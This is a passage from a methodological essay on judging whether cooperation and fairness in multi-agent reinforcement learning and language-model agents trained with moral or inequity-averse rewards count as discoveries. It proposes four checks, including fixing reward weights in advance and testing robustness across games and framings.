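Four checks would help separate what researchers found from what they built into the rewards. First, the designer should fix the term, including its weights, before seeing the agents' results. The 2018 sweep over α and β fails this check. The 2023 moral rewards come closer, because their formulas came from moral theories and the size of the norm-based rewards, 5, came from the largest payoff in the three games. For inequity aversion, a designer could take the average human weights from Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis and divide them by 40 to offset the likely smoothing, which gives an α of about 0.012 and a β of about 0.008. Cooperation at those weights would be much better evidence about people than cooperation at weights chosen because they produce it.

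Researchers should also try rival terms, including hostile ones and ones with no moral content. The populations in the 2024 study are a good model for the first kind, and Mohamed and colleagues' rescaling control is a good model for the second. If very different terms lead to the same outcome, that outcome isn't evidence for any one of them over the others. In the 2023 study, the utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents all cooperated fully with one another, so that result doesn't help decide between the three theories.

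The outcome measure must not be something the agents were already rewarded for. Tennant and colleagues state that two of their three measures are also rewards: the utilitarian agent maximises total payoff, and the equality agent maximises the equality measure. A high score on an agent's own measure shows only that the agent learned. (The equality agents did worse on equality than the other moral agents.) The third measure, the lowest payoff in a pair, is more informative because no agent was trained to maximise it. Similarly, when agents are inequity-averse, a high equality score is weaker evidence than a high collective return, unless the designer chose the weights to raise that return.

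Finally, the result should hold when the game and the agents change. The later runs by Mohamed and colleagues showed that inequity aversion has a mixed record here. Tennant and colleagues tested their language models in four games not used in training. The deontological model kept its rule, but the utilitarian model cooperated even in a game where the highest total required defecting, so it had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise welfare. Swapping the meanings of the two action names from training also changed the models' behaviour. *Pedagogical Games* had more success, reporting that training on numerical games with moral rewards reduced a model's harmful actions in unrelated environments by up to 35%. But this worked only with repeated public goods games, not with two-player reciprocity games, and only when the game's difficulty suited the model.

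Language models also need to be tested for sensitivity to wording. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that how morally language-model agents behave varies with a game's moral framing as well as its structure, and that every model cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in a public goods game. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites evidence that language models' verdicts on moral dilemmas shift between samples and with superficial changes to the text. For any kind of agent, Ghasemi and Crowley suggest swapping its partners or reversing its incentives to see whether a disposition lasts.

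By these standards, the best candidate for a discovery about fairness is probably the near-equal sharing that McKee and colleagues saw in Cleanup among mixed populations with a mean target of 75°, because the equality score did not measure what those agents were rewarded for pursuing. The result is weaker because the researchers had tuned the penalty to increase collective return, and because the same kind of population shared less equally than selfish agents did in HarvestPatch. Repeating the experiment with the penalty fixed in advance, a uniform population at 75° for comparison and a different learning algorithm would show whether near-equal shares can reliably emerge among agents that are not trying to produce them.
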